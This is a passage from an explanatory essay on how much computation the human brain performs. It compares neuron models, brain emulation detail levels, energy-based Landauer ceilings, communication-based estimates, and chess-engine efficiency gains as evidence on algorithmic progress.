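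The standard ELM neuron reached the required accuracy, an AUC of 0.991, with about 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. A second version, Branch-ELM, adds up the signals on each stretch of dendrite and passes only the sums to the small network. It needed 8,104 parameters, and the smallest successful version had 5,329.

If each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the models give the following totals for 10^11 neurons.

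| Model of the same simulated cell | Parameters | AUC for spikes | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
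| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 × 10^17 |

The first five models predict the cell's spikes about equally well, but the amount of computation they need varies by a factor of nearly 2,000. Both studies modeled the same cell, so the figure of 2 × 10^21 was high mostly because the network used was poorly suited to the task.

The model in the last row fits poorly, but it shows how assuming 2 FLOP per parameter affects the totals. Even with the simplest spiking neuron, the whole brain needs 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s if a program reads every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. A program running Branch-ELM could avoid much of this computation because all the model's synapses have the same decay time. It could keep one running total for each branch and add to it only when a spike arrives. The smallest version has 45 branches with 65 synapses each, so 2,925 of its 5,329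 parameters are synaptic weights that would then need almost no computation. The remaining parameters, roughly 2,400, would need about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

These totals also assume that every neuron is as complicated as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, but most of the brain's neurons are the tiny granule cells of the cerebellum. Running the smallest Branch-ELM in this efficient way for only the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum would take about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, just inside Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. On the other hand, a human neuron with 10,000 synapses would probably need a larger model than a simulated rat cell with 1,278.

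The small models benefited from the order of the inputs in the data. Neighbouring inputs usually belonged to neighbouring synapses, and Branch-ELM predicted less well when the researchers ignored that order. Using it for a real brain would require knowing where each synapse sits on its neuron. Spieler and colleagues also warn that the model size required depends on what counts as a good enough fit.

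Dario Amodei has suggested a more general reason to expect that dendrites need little extra computation. Many of their effects amount to adding up a group of inputs and then applying a nonlinear operation, one whose output is not proportional to its input. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more such groups than it has inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with 1,000 inputs:

- Without dendrites: 1,000 additions + 10 FLOP for one nonlinear operation = 1,010 FLOP.
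- With ten dendritic groups: 10 × (100 additions + 10 FLOP) + 10 additions + 10 FLOP = 1,120 FLOP.

Even with one group per input, the total would be only about eleven times higher. Branch-ELM supports grouping inputs, since it was accurate enough with simple sums within each branch. But the comparison assumes that the program processes every synapse at every time step. If it processes only arriving spikes, 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second need about 1 FLOP per millisecond, while a hundred dendritic groups updated every millisecond would need about 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond.

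Both studies also depend on the simulated cell being a good copy of a real one. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that it isn't obvious that such models capture everything a neuron does. They may also include detail that doesn't matter for the brain's tasks.

The difficulty of imitating a neuron also doesn't show that the neuron does difficult work. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but the hurricane can't perform the supercomputer's calculations. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a neuron's abilities directly by teaching a living pyramidal cell a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this.

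A computer model of one neuron can learn hard tasks. A larger ELM neuron, with 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters, was 77 per cent accurate at detecting whether a path connected two dots in a picture that it received one pixel at a time. The standard transformer in the same comparison failed to learn the task at all. But Spieler and colleagues trained the ELM neuron with a method that real neurons almost certainly don't use, and they caution against drawing direct conclusions about what biological neurons can learn.

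### From populations to single molecules

A model could also track the thousands of kinds of molecule in a neuron. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out levels of detail at which a machine could copy a particular brain. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. Their estimates of the computation required rise steeply with the level of detail.

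| Level | What the model follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | spikes of each neuron and effects of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages and currents throughout each cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 |
| Protein complexes | states of groups of proteins | 10^27 |
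| Single molecules | random behaviour of individual molecules | 10^43 |

These models describe neurons at different levels of detail, and a higher compute estimate is not evidence that the brain uses the extra detail. A program that emulates an old computer can usually ignore the physics of the computer's circuits, but reproducing an analogue video effect may require simulating the electronics in detail, because the output depends on the circuits' physical behaviour.

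Sandberg and Bostrom needed this much detail partly because they did not want to depend on knowing how the brain works. They hypothesized that one could copy a brain from a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. Without knowing what the brain uses a process for, someone who takes this approach can't leave it out on the grounds that it does nothing useful, so the simulation needs more computation.

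At the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap", participants in an informal poll roughly agreed that emulating a brain requires a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome. The roadmap estimates that the first needs 10^18 FLOP/s and the second 10^25, a difference of a factor of ten million. The thirteen participants included Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had both published much lower estimates of the brain's computing power. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are also more likely than most to think it feasible, so the poll is weak evidence of what neuroscientists believe.

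The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that estimates based on neurons miss the computing done by molecules. He counted as many as 10^17 proteins in the brain as possible processors and, at a million calculations a second for each, estimated a total of about 10^23 a second. Proteins do process signals inside cells, but counting each one as a separate processor assumes that its individual activity affects thought and can't be captured by a simpler model of the cell.

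Carlsmith's mechanistic method, unlike Thagard's count, requires a model neuron only to receive and send the right signals. Processes inside a neuron can affect the brain's tasks only by changing the signals it sends to other cells. The model can therefore leave out other internal detail, however many molecules are involved, but researchers still have to find out how complicated the relation between incoming and outgoing signals is.

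### What large simulations have reproduced

Running a large simulation may not be the best way to find out how much detail is necessary. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. By 2025, clusters of graphics processors had run simulations that approached the size of the human brain, and a single processor could simulate an insect's entire nervous system. For mammalian brains, the main hardware limits were memory and the connections between processors, not arithmetic.

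The largest of these simulations, by Wenlian Lu and colleagues, ran up to 86 billion simple spiking neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. Its 47.8 trillion synapses come to about 560 per neuron, below even the low estimate of 1,000 for the real brain. With adjusted parameters, the network reproduced the changes in blood oxygen that a scanner records in a resting person, and it responded to visual input in a simple task. Matching a brain scan is a weak test of the neuron model because each point in the scan averages the activity of many neurons. The network also did not reason, speak or remember as a person does.

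A simulation of the mouse cortex used more detail and fewer cells. In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about nine million neurons, each with several compartments, and 26 billion synapses. They showed that a computer can run a model of this size and detail, but not that the simulated cortex could do anything a mouse does.

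The best evidence about behaviour comes from a much smaller brain, the adult fruit fly's, modelled with much simpler neurons. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues built the model from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, treating each neuron as a basic integrate-and-fire unit. By activating the model's taste neurons, they predicted which other neurons help to start feeding, and experiments on real flies agreed with most of the predictions. At 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, updating all these neurons takes less than 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s.

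The wiring and a very simple model neuron seem to be enough for some of a fly's reflexes. The model did not include learning, gap junctions or the slow chemicals that change how whole circuits work. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models in general still largely omit such chemicals. Behaviour that depends on hunger, sleep or experience may therefore need a more detailed model.

### Accurate enough for what

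Researchers have no agreed standard for how accurate a model neuron must be. Neuroscientists still debate when the exact timing of spikes matters and when the average rate is enough. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many parts of the brain but not all.

A model neuron can have an AUC of 0.99 and still make large errors. Suppose it wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds without one, the rate Beniaguev and colleagues set for their integrate-and-fire test. It would add about two false spikes a second, which is more than a typical cortical neuron fires. Some of these may fall within a few milliseconds of a real spike. Those near misses would matter little if the brain relies on firing rates, but could matter a great deal if it relies on precise spike timing.

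Sandberg and Bostrom suggest using the brain's noise as the standard for how accurate a model must be. A brain probably contains chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow, so no model could follow its exact course for long. In a network simulation, Izhikevich and Edelman altered one spike out of millions, and within half a second the whole pattern of firing was different. Real brains keep working despite random changes in spike timing. If a model's errors are smaller than this noise, its behaviour should be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

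It is hard to tell which variation in a neuron's firing is noise. A neuron that responds differently to the same picture on two occasions may be unreliable, or it may be receiving other inputs that nobody has measured. Correlations between predicted and actual firing don't resolve this, because they give no extra weight to the signals that matter most. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, pointed out to Carlsmith that a model could score well and still fail to predict the response to a tiger in the bushes. Checking whether an error matters requires knowing the neuron's function, which is unknown in most of the brain.

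The published successes of simple neuron models are hard to interpret. In one review, simple models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, but the experiments used brain tissue in a dish and injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. In 2003, a two-layer network accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the output of a simulated pyramidal cell, compared with 82 per cent for a single layer. However, that test did not require millisecond precision, for which Beniaguev and colleagues later used seven layers to model a different simulated cell.

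Simulations of the worm *C. elegans* show that more computing power doesn't settle how much detail a model neuron needs. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the behaviour of the worm's nervous system. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that combined the worm's wiring with a simulated body could reproduce specific behaviours, but not everything the worm does.

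Researchers lack the data to simulate the worm accurately, not the computing power. Hodgkin-Huxley models of all 302 neurons would take about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and even 302 copies of the seven-layer network would take only 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 6 per cent of the capacity of a V100. But a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how each cell responds, and many different settings of a model often fit passive recordings equally well. The worm shows how hard it is to build an accurate model, but it provides little evidence of how much computation one would need.

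Jonas and Kording's experiment on the simulated 6502 microprocessor suggests that even complete data might not be enough. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, would still start. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games. These transistors do small, general jobs that only one game happened to need, but a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in an animal might conclude that the parts specialise in one behaviour.

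Engineers know which details of a chip can be ignored. A transistor's exact voltage doesn't matter as long as the circuit reads it correctly as a 0 or a 1. Jonas and Kording's methods did not reveal which details can be ignored, and neuroscientists who use similar methods on brains, with much less data, may be equally unable to tell which details of a neuron matter.

### Who has to prove what

No decisive test has shown how much detail a model neuron needs, so estimates depend on what researchers assume by default. Some assume that a simple neuron is adequate until someone shows that it fails, while others assume that biological detail matters until someone shows that a model can do without it.

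The first group can point to artificial networks, which do difficult things with units much simpler than any realistic neuron. Engineers can often replace the nonlinear operation in those units with a different one, which suggests that its exact form isn't critical. Christiano added that the Hodgkin-Huxley model doesn't look useful from a computer scientist's point of view, since it is hard to name a task for which it would be a better building block than something simpler. Evolution may also support this view, since neurons in the human brain are not very different from those of simple animals, which probably used them for simple tasks.

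Biological circuits provide some support too. About thirty neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that control the stomach's muscles, and single-compartment models reproduce these rhythms well. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different cell properties and synaptic strengths could produce almost the same rhythm. A program that only had to produce the rhythm would not need to copy any one set of values precisely.

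But the same circuit also gives a reason to use more detailed models. Eve Marder, who has studied it for decades, told Carlsmith that its biological mechanisms also allow smooth transitions between modes of operation, which most models fail to reproduce. A simple model may therefore look adequate only because researchers tested it under one set of conditions.

Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, argued that many common simplifications lack a solid scientific basis and are closer to habit. Simple models are popular partly because they take little computation to run and are easy to fit to data and understand, but these advantages don't show that the models are sufficient. He also read the evolutionary evidence differently, since evolution works by adding complexity. In his view, researchers need detailed models first to discover what they can safely leave out. Larson's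 experience with the worm made him doubt that very simple neurons would be enough.

The success of artificial networks shows that simple units can do hard tasks when engineers are free to choose how many to use and how to connect them. The first group sometimes draws a broader conclusion, but this success doesn't show that 10^11 simple units, connected like the neurons of a brain, would do what the brain does. If each cortical neuron computes as much as several hundred simple units, a machine made of simple units might need several hundred times as many.

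The reasonable default also depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone who wants to copy a particular person's brain must not leave out a process that turns out to matter, and so has good reason to start with too much detail. Someone who wants to know how much computation is enough for a task can use any method that works, so a process matters only if no calculation that needs less compute can replace it. For the second purpose, Carlsmith's best guess was that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, which would take 10^17 FLOP/s in total, would be more than enough. He thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about this part of the estimate.

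Zanichelli and colleagues propose experiments to find out how much detail a model neuron needs, starting with the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would map the wiring, molecules and activity of the same individual animal, build a model from the data, and test which biological details the model needs to behave like the animal. No one has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain.

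## Ceilings from energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. The limit method combines these into an upper bound on the brain's computation, which could hold even if every dendrite and protein contributed. Some physical limits are too high to be useful. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. The brain's actual energy use gives a much lower bound.

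### Landauer's principle

A machine erases information when it replaces its inputs with a result from which they can't be recovered. For example, 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both give 5, so a machine that keeps only the 5 has erased which numbers were added. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasure always uses energy. Erasure reduces the number of states the machine could be in, which lowers the machine's disorder. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total disorder of the machine and its surroundings can't fall, so the machine must release heat, which makes the surroundings more disordered.

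The minimum is kT ln 2 per erased bit. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 (about 0.693) is the natural logarithm of the number of values a bit can have. Carlsmith applies this to a brain at 310 kelvin:

- 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.
- 20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit = about 7 × 10^21 erased bits per second.

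The brain spends some of its 20 watts on maintenance, such as making proteins. Loose estimates put this share at 40 per cent, and subtracting it lowers the ceiling to 4 × 10^21. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that a review by Jamadar's laboratory found that a brain performing a task uses only 5 per cent more energy than one at rest. Counting only that extra watt would lower the ceiling to about 3 × 10^20, but a task presumably also depends on activity that continues at rest.

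Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a higher ceiling of 1.6 × 10^22 operations a second. He states the same formula but gives the minimum as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, less than half the correct value. He most likely used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm, which gives 1.29 × 10^-21. The error raises his ceiling by a factor of 2.3, which matters little when estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

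### From erased bits to FLOP/s

A limit on erased bits still has to be converted into a limit on the FLOP/s that a computer would need, which would be easy if the brain did ordinary arithmetic. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Digital circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps, and by one estimate the most efficient current multiplier design erases 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers. The table also gives ceilings based on ATP, the cell's fuel. One ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

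| Assumed minimum for each FLOP | Highest FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 1 erased bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8 erased bits | 8 × 10^20 |
| 1 molecule of ATP | 2 × 10^20 |
| 10 molecules of ATP | 2 × 10^19 |
| 512 erased bits | 10^19 |

But the brain may not do anything like ordinary arithmetic. Carlsmith explains the problem by extending his bridge comparison. Suppose each brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build a new one. But a steel bridge may need very little mortar, so the amount of mortar wouldn't show how many bricks it would take to replace the steel.

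A computation can require a great many FLOP even if, in principle, it need not erase any bits. Factoring a large product of two primes is an example. The product has only one pair of prime factors, and multiplying them recovers it, so a machine that replaces the product with its factors loses no information.

In principle, a machine can do any computation reversibly by saving enough intermediate results to undo each step, then running the steps backwards to clear its memory. The extra time and memory that reversible computing takes seem manageable, though some researchers dispute this. Landauer's principle alone therefore sets no upper bound on the computation a 20-watt brain could do.

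Getting a bound requires two more claims: that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. The physicist Jared Kaplan expected computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation, because there are few complicated things one can do with a single bit before discarding it. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that perception discards a lot of information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to an answer such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or right.

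Riedel's example shows that the brain erases information, but not that it erases a bit at every step. According to one estimate that Carlsmith cites, the retina receives 36 gigabits a second and sends on 20 megabits. Discarding the difference would use only about one part in 200 billion of the erasure budget. For the ceiling to hold, most of the erasing would have to happen in the intermediate steps, which nobody understands.

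Paul Christiano doubted that irreversible operations are the natural default. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* records his example of proteins that directly multiply large matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks use. Landauer's principle would require these multiplications to be reversible, but he thought they would be just as useful for deep learning. If evolution had found such proteins, brains might have relied on them from the start. He considered this extremely unlikely because of the hardware it would require, not because of Landauer's principle.

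### How far above the minimum the brain works

A reversible computer needs parts that waste almost no energy, which are extremely hard to build. For each FLOP, a V100 uses about a billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A reversible computer has to work with whatever state each component is in, whereas an ordinary computer can spend energy to force the component into a known state before the next step. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, has said that practical reversible machines would make today's best devices look as crude as stone tablets.

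The brain doesn't look like such a machine. It is warm, its parts are large by molecular standards, and it relies on diffusion, which is irreversible. It also has to make its signals strong enough to stand out from noise. Sandberg cites a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that divides the energy between spikes and synapses:

- 10^11 neurons × 1 spike per second × 10^-10 joules = 10 watts.
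- 10^15 synapses × 1 signal per second × 10^-14 joules = 10 watts.

On these figures, a signal at a synapse uses about three million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and a spike uses more than 30 billion times that minimum. If the brain's basic operation is a signal at a synapse, the ceiling of 7 × 10^21 is millions of times too high.

Sandberg also makes a comparison in which synapses look very efficient, because it sets the energy a synapse uses against the arithmetic needed to simulate its electrical behaviour in detail. He imagines a Hodgkin-Huxley model running at each of 8,000 synapses per neuron, at 1.2 million FLOP/s each. By his figures this is only 16.6 times below the Landauer limit, or 7 times with the correct value for the energy per bit. If a synapse is counted as only passing on one signal, it looks wasteful by a factor of millions.

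Sandberg's estimate of how much information the brain loses supports the same conclusion as Meier's figures. Monteforte and Wolf found that networks of a simple model neuron lose about one bit of information about their earlier state per neuron per spike. At one spike a second, 10^11 neurons would lose 10^11 bits a second, which takes a minimum of only 3 × 10^-10 watts. The brain uses nearly 10^11 times as much. Sandberg considers this a very weak bound, since it comes from one simple model and a real neuron may lose much more.

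Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, find that a neuron's computation falls short of the best possible number of bits per joule by a factor of 10^8, a smaller gap than Sandberg's. In their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they attribute only 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. Starting from 0.1 watts instead of 20 would account for a factor of 200 in the difference between the two results. It would also lower the erasure ceiling for the cortex to about 3 × 10^19 bits a second. However, the split between computation and communication depends on their definition of computation, which excludes spikes. Someone who regards the spike as the neuron's decision would count more of the energy as computation.

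Some biological machinery comes close to the Landauer limit. Kempes and colleagues estimated that cells assembling proteins from amino acids use only about ten times that minimum per step. Frank thought it possible that some nearly reversible processes in the brain also play a part in computation. Evidence that spikes are wasteful doesn't show whether molecular processes that researchers haven't examined are wasteful too.

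Christiano was willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP for work worth one FLOP, which gives the ceiling of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found such arguments about the brain's hardware more persuasive than those about its algorithms, and noted that they hardly use Landauer's principle. They go directly from the energy the brain's mechanisms use to the FLOP/s required. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit therefore has no special importance, and the more energy each operation takes, the lower the ceiling.

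The ceiling matters most for the highest estimates. If every neuron needed the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A machine that erased 8 bits per FLOP would then erase 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second, more than twice what 20 watts allows. The emulations that Sandberg and Bostrom put at 10^22 FLOP/s and above also exceed the ceiling. Copying a particular brain might still require that much computation, but if the hardware arguments are right, matching what a brain can do would not.

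### Counting molecules as operations

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count chemical events instead of erased bits. They define a "bio-op" as an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as the formation or breaking of a chemical bond. In the brain they count each release or binding of a neurotransmitter molecule:

- 10^11 neurons × 10 spikes per second × 1,000 synapses per neuron = 10^15 synaptic events per second.
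- 10^15 events × 10,000 molecules per event = 10^19 bio-ops per second.

The total of 10^19 bio-ops is below the Landauer ceiling but 10,000 times the number of synaptic events. That factor of 10,000 comes entirely from how a bio-op is defined. A model that needs only the combined effect of the 10,000 molecules can represent it with one number, so 10^19 bio-ops could correspond to 10^15 FLOP.

They estimate that the whole body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops a second and conclude that the brain accounts for at most a few per cent. Their stated inputs give a lower range. They assume that 1 to 10 per cent of the body's 100 watts goes directly into bio-ops, at 0.1 to 1 electronvolt each, which works out to between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^20 a second. The brain's 10^19 would then be at least 1.6 per cent of the body's total, and would exceed that total at the low end of the range.

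They also compare the body with the world's computers, which they estimate perform 10^20 to 10^22 logical operations a second. This comparison counts the body's operations molecule by molecule, but counts only 10 to 100 billion operations a second for each processor. If every transistor switch were counted too, a single V100 would perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, more than the brain.

### Estimating computation from signal traffic

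The communication method starts from signal traffic because moving information can take far more energy than doing arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* argues that if signal traffic limits the brain too, it may be a better basis than arithmetic for comparing brains with computers.

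Computer scientists measure this ability in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The computer builds a graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and searches through it. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. In a brain, the points are neurons, the edges are synapses, and a spike that arrives at a synapse traverses an edge. On this basis, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain. Eight supercomputers averaged 1.7 billion TEPS for each teraFLOP/s (10^12 FLOP/s) of arithmetic. If the brain has the same ratio:

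- 0.18 × 10^14 ÷ 1.7 × 10^9 = about 10,600 teraFLOP/s, or 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s.
- 6.4 × 10^14 ÷ 1.7 × 10^9 = about 376,000 teraFLOP/s, or 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

This estimate is not fully independent of the mechanistic method, because the brain's TEPS are its synaptic events per second. The ratio of FLOPS to TEPS therefore amounts to about 590 FLOP per synaptic event. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per event based on what a synapse does. The figure of 590 comes from the design of eight supercomputers, and there is no obvious reason it should apply to a synapse.

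Christiano's version measures communication in bytes. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of the spike matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike could come at any of about 1,000 moments, so recording its timing takes 10 bits. Timing to the nearest microsecond would only double this to 20 bits, so the estimate isn't very sensitive to precision. Christiano combined this with the roughly 10^8 axons that connect the brain's two halves and estimates of the total length of the brain's wiring. He arrived at 10^9 bytes a second of long-distance traffic and 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons. A V100 can handle 300 times the first figure and 10 times the second.

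He then reasoned that if two computers are comparable in one respect and nothing else is known, the best guess is that they are comparable in other respects too. This would put the brain at or below the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. But we know more about the brain than its signal traffic, and the estimate depends heavily on which measure one uses to compare them. The table scales the V100's FLOP/s by four measures.

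| Measure | Brain ÷ V100 | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 1/300 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power | 1/15 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 1/10 | 10^13 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 3,000 to 30,000 | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

The highest result is ten million times the lowest, so the simple version of the argument can't support a narrow estimate. Christiano preferred a model of how much performance a designer gains from adding communication or computation. If each brings diminishing returns, spending about half the resources on each is reasonable under many assumptions. A brain with 10^20 FLOP/s and only 10^11 bytes a second of local traffic would then look badly designed, because evolution could have improved it by shifting resources to communication. But Levy and Calvert's ratio of 35 to 1 is far from an even split. The balance also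 differs between kinds of computer. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, traditional processors do much less computation per unit of communication than graphics processors, so applying their ratio to the brain would give a very low estimate.

A more basic objection is that a process with only a few bits of input and output can still involve a lot of computation. Christiano raised it about single neurons. The signals arriving at a neuron could encode a logical formula, and the neuron could spike if some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. The output would be one bit, but 50 variables have about 10^15 combinations, and for the hardest formulas no known method does much better than trying them all. Christiano doubted that neurons do anything like this. But the communication method has to assume that they don't, because the traffic between neurons doesn't show how much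 computation happens inside them.

### Ten bits per second

The same objection applies more strongly to a much lower figure, roughly 10 bits per second, from Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech. Carlsmith had consulted Meister about the retina. Zheng and Meister reviewed nearly a century of measurements of human performance and found rates between about 5 and 20 bits per second, according to Scientific American. The news site ZME Science reports that their evidence included reaction times and typing speeds. For example, a fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit because the preceding text makes it largely predictable.

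The idea predates their review. In 2016, Sandberg mentioned people who argued that the brain's conscious bandwidth, perhaps 40 bits a second or less, is what really matters. If such a number measured the brain's computation, almost any computer ever built would have been fast enough to match human thinking.

A bit rate measures output, which can be far smaller than the computation needed to produce it. At ten tokens a second, Mistral Large 4 writes about 45 characters a second, or 45 bits at roughly one bit per character. It uses about 10^12 FLOP/s, more than 20 billion FLOP for each bit. Most of that computation goes into choosing the next word, and the number of bits in the word doesn't show how much computation the choice took.

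Ten bits a second may also be too low as a measure of behaviour. Experiments on typing or reaction times count only the choices the experimenter has defined as part of the task. A typist also keeps her balance, steers ten fingers and corrects small errors of movement, none of which appears in the text. Including this would raise the rate, perhaps by a large factor, though it would still be a rate of output. The lower figure could be defended as a measure of deliberate choice, since people seem to make only a few such choices at a time. But a machine that matched a person would also have to do the perception and motor control those choices depend on.

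## How far better algorithms lower the cost of a fixed task

All the estimates so far assume something about how efficiently a program could do the brain's work, and for most of that work no program exists to test the assumption. For tasks computers already do, researchers can measure efficiency directly. They fix a level of performance, such as playing chess as well as the world champion, and find the least computation each year's software needs to reach it. Faster chips don't change the number of operations, so any fall in it comes from better software.

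The performance level at which programs are compared affects the result. New chess programs are built for much faster computers than old ones, so some of their advantage appears only on fast machines. To separate this from improvement at the old task, Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two experiments, each of which yields a ratio of the old program's computing time to the new program's. One runs the new program on old hardware and cuts its computing time until it barely beats the old program. The other gives the old program more time on new hardware until it matches the new one. He expected the second ratio to be larger, because it also includes the new program's adaptation to bigger computers.

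### Champion-level chess

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose moves with special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec had derived from the retina. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the near-even match supported his figure. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) adds that hardly anyone else could use their brain so efficiently for chess.

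A later program needed far less computation to play at Kasparov's level. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, by making it play thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for a task but the software is not yet good enough to use them. Kasparov's rating was about 2850 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Stockfish 8 reached that rating at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. The calculation is:

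- 3,000,000 MIPS ÷ 68 MIPS = about 44,000 times less computation for champion-level play.

If Kasparov's share of brainpower is still a thirtieth, Moravec's check now gives a very different total:

- With Deep Blue: 3,000,000 MIPS × 30 = about 10^8 MIPS for the brain.
- With Stockfish 8: 68 MIPS × 30 = about 2,000 MIPS for the brain.

The second total is only twice what Moravec allowed for a single retina, so it can't be right. If we instead keep his figure of 10^8 MIPS for the brain, Kasparov used about one part in 1.5 million of his brainpower on chess. Nothing about chess makes one thirtieth a more likely fraction. Moravec's fraction looked reasonable because Deep Blue happened to need as much computation as it did, so the match did not support his estimate.

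The factor of 44,000 is uncertain. Hippke repeated the test a year later and counted the positions Stockfish searched, because MIPS ratings are a poor guide to how fast a computer plays chess. In Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Stockfish is rated 2802 when it searches 68,300 positions per move and 2977 when it searches 136,500. A rating of 2850 therefore takes roughly 83,000. Hippke matched this to an ordinary PC of 1997, three years later than the PC in the first test. Moravec put such PCs at over 100 MIPS, and at 300 MIPS the computation needed for champion-level play would still have fallen 10,000-fold. An earlier PC may have been enough, since a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995, which Hippke lists at 6,200 positions a second, would search 83,000 positions in about 13 seconds.

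Deep Blue's exact strength makes little difference to how much computation Stockfish needs to match it. AI Impacts notes that winning one match did not prove Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov. Hippke somewhat arbitrarily assigned it 2900, but Stockfish would need only about a fifth more computation to reach 2900 than to reach 2850.

More importantly, Deep Blue used simple methods and won by speed, so part of the 44,000-fold fall reflects its inefficiency. PC programs of the time did not reach Kasparov's level on ordinary hardware until about 2006. Hippke estimated Stockfish's advantage over them at about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude.

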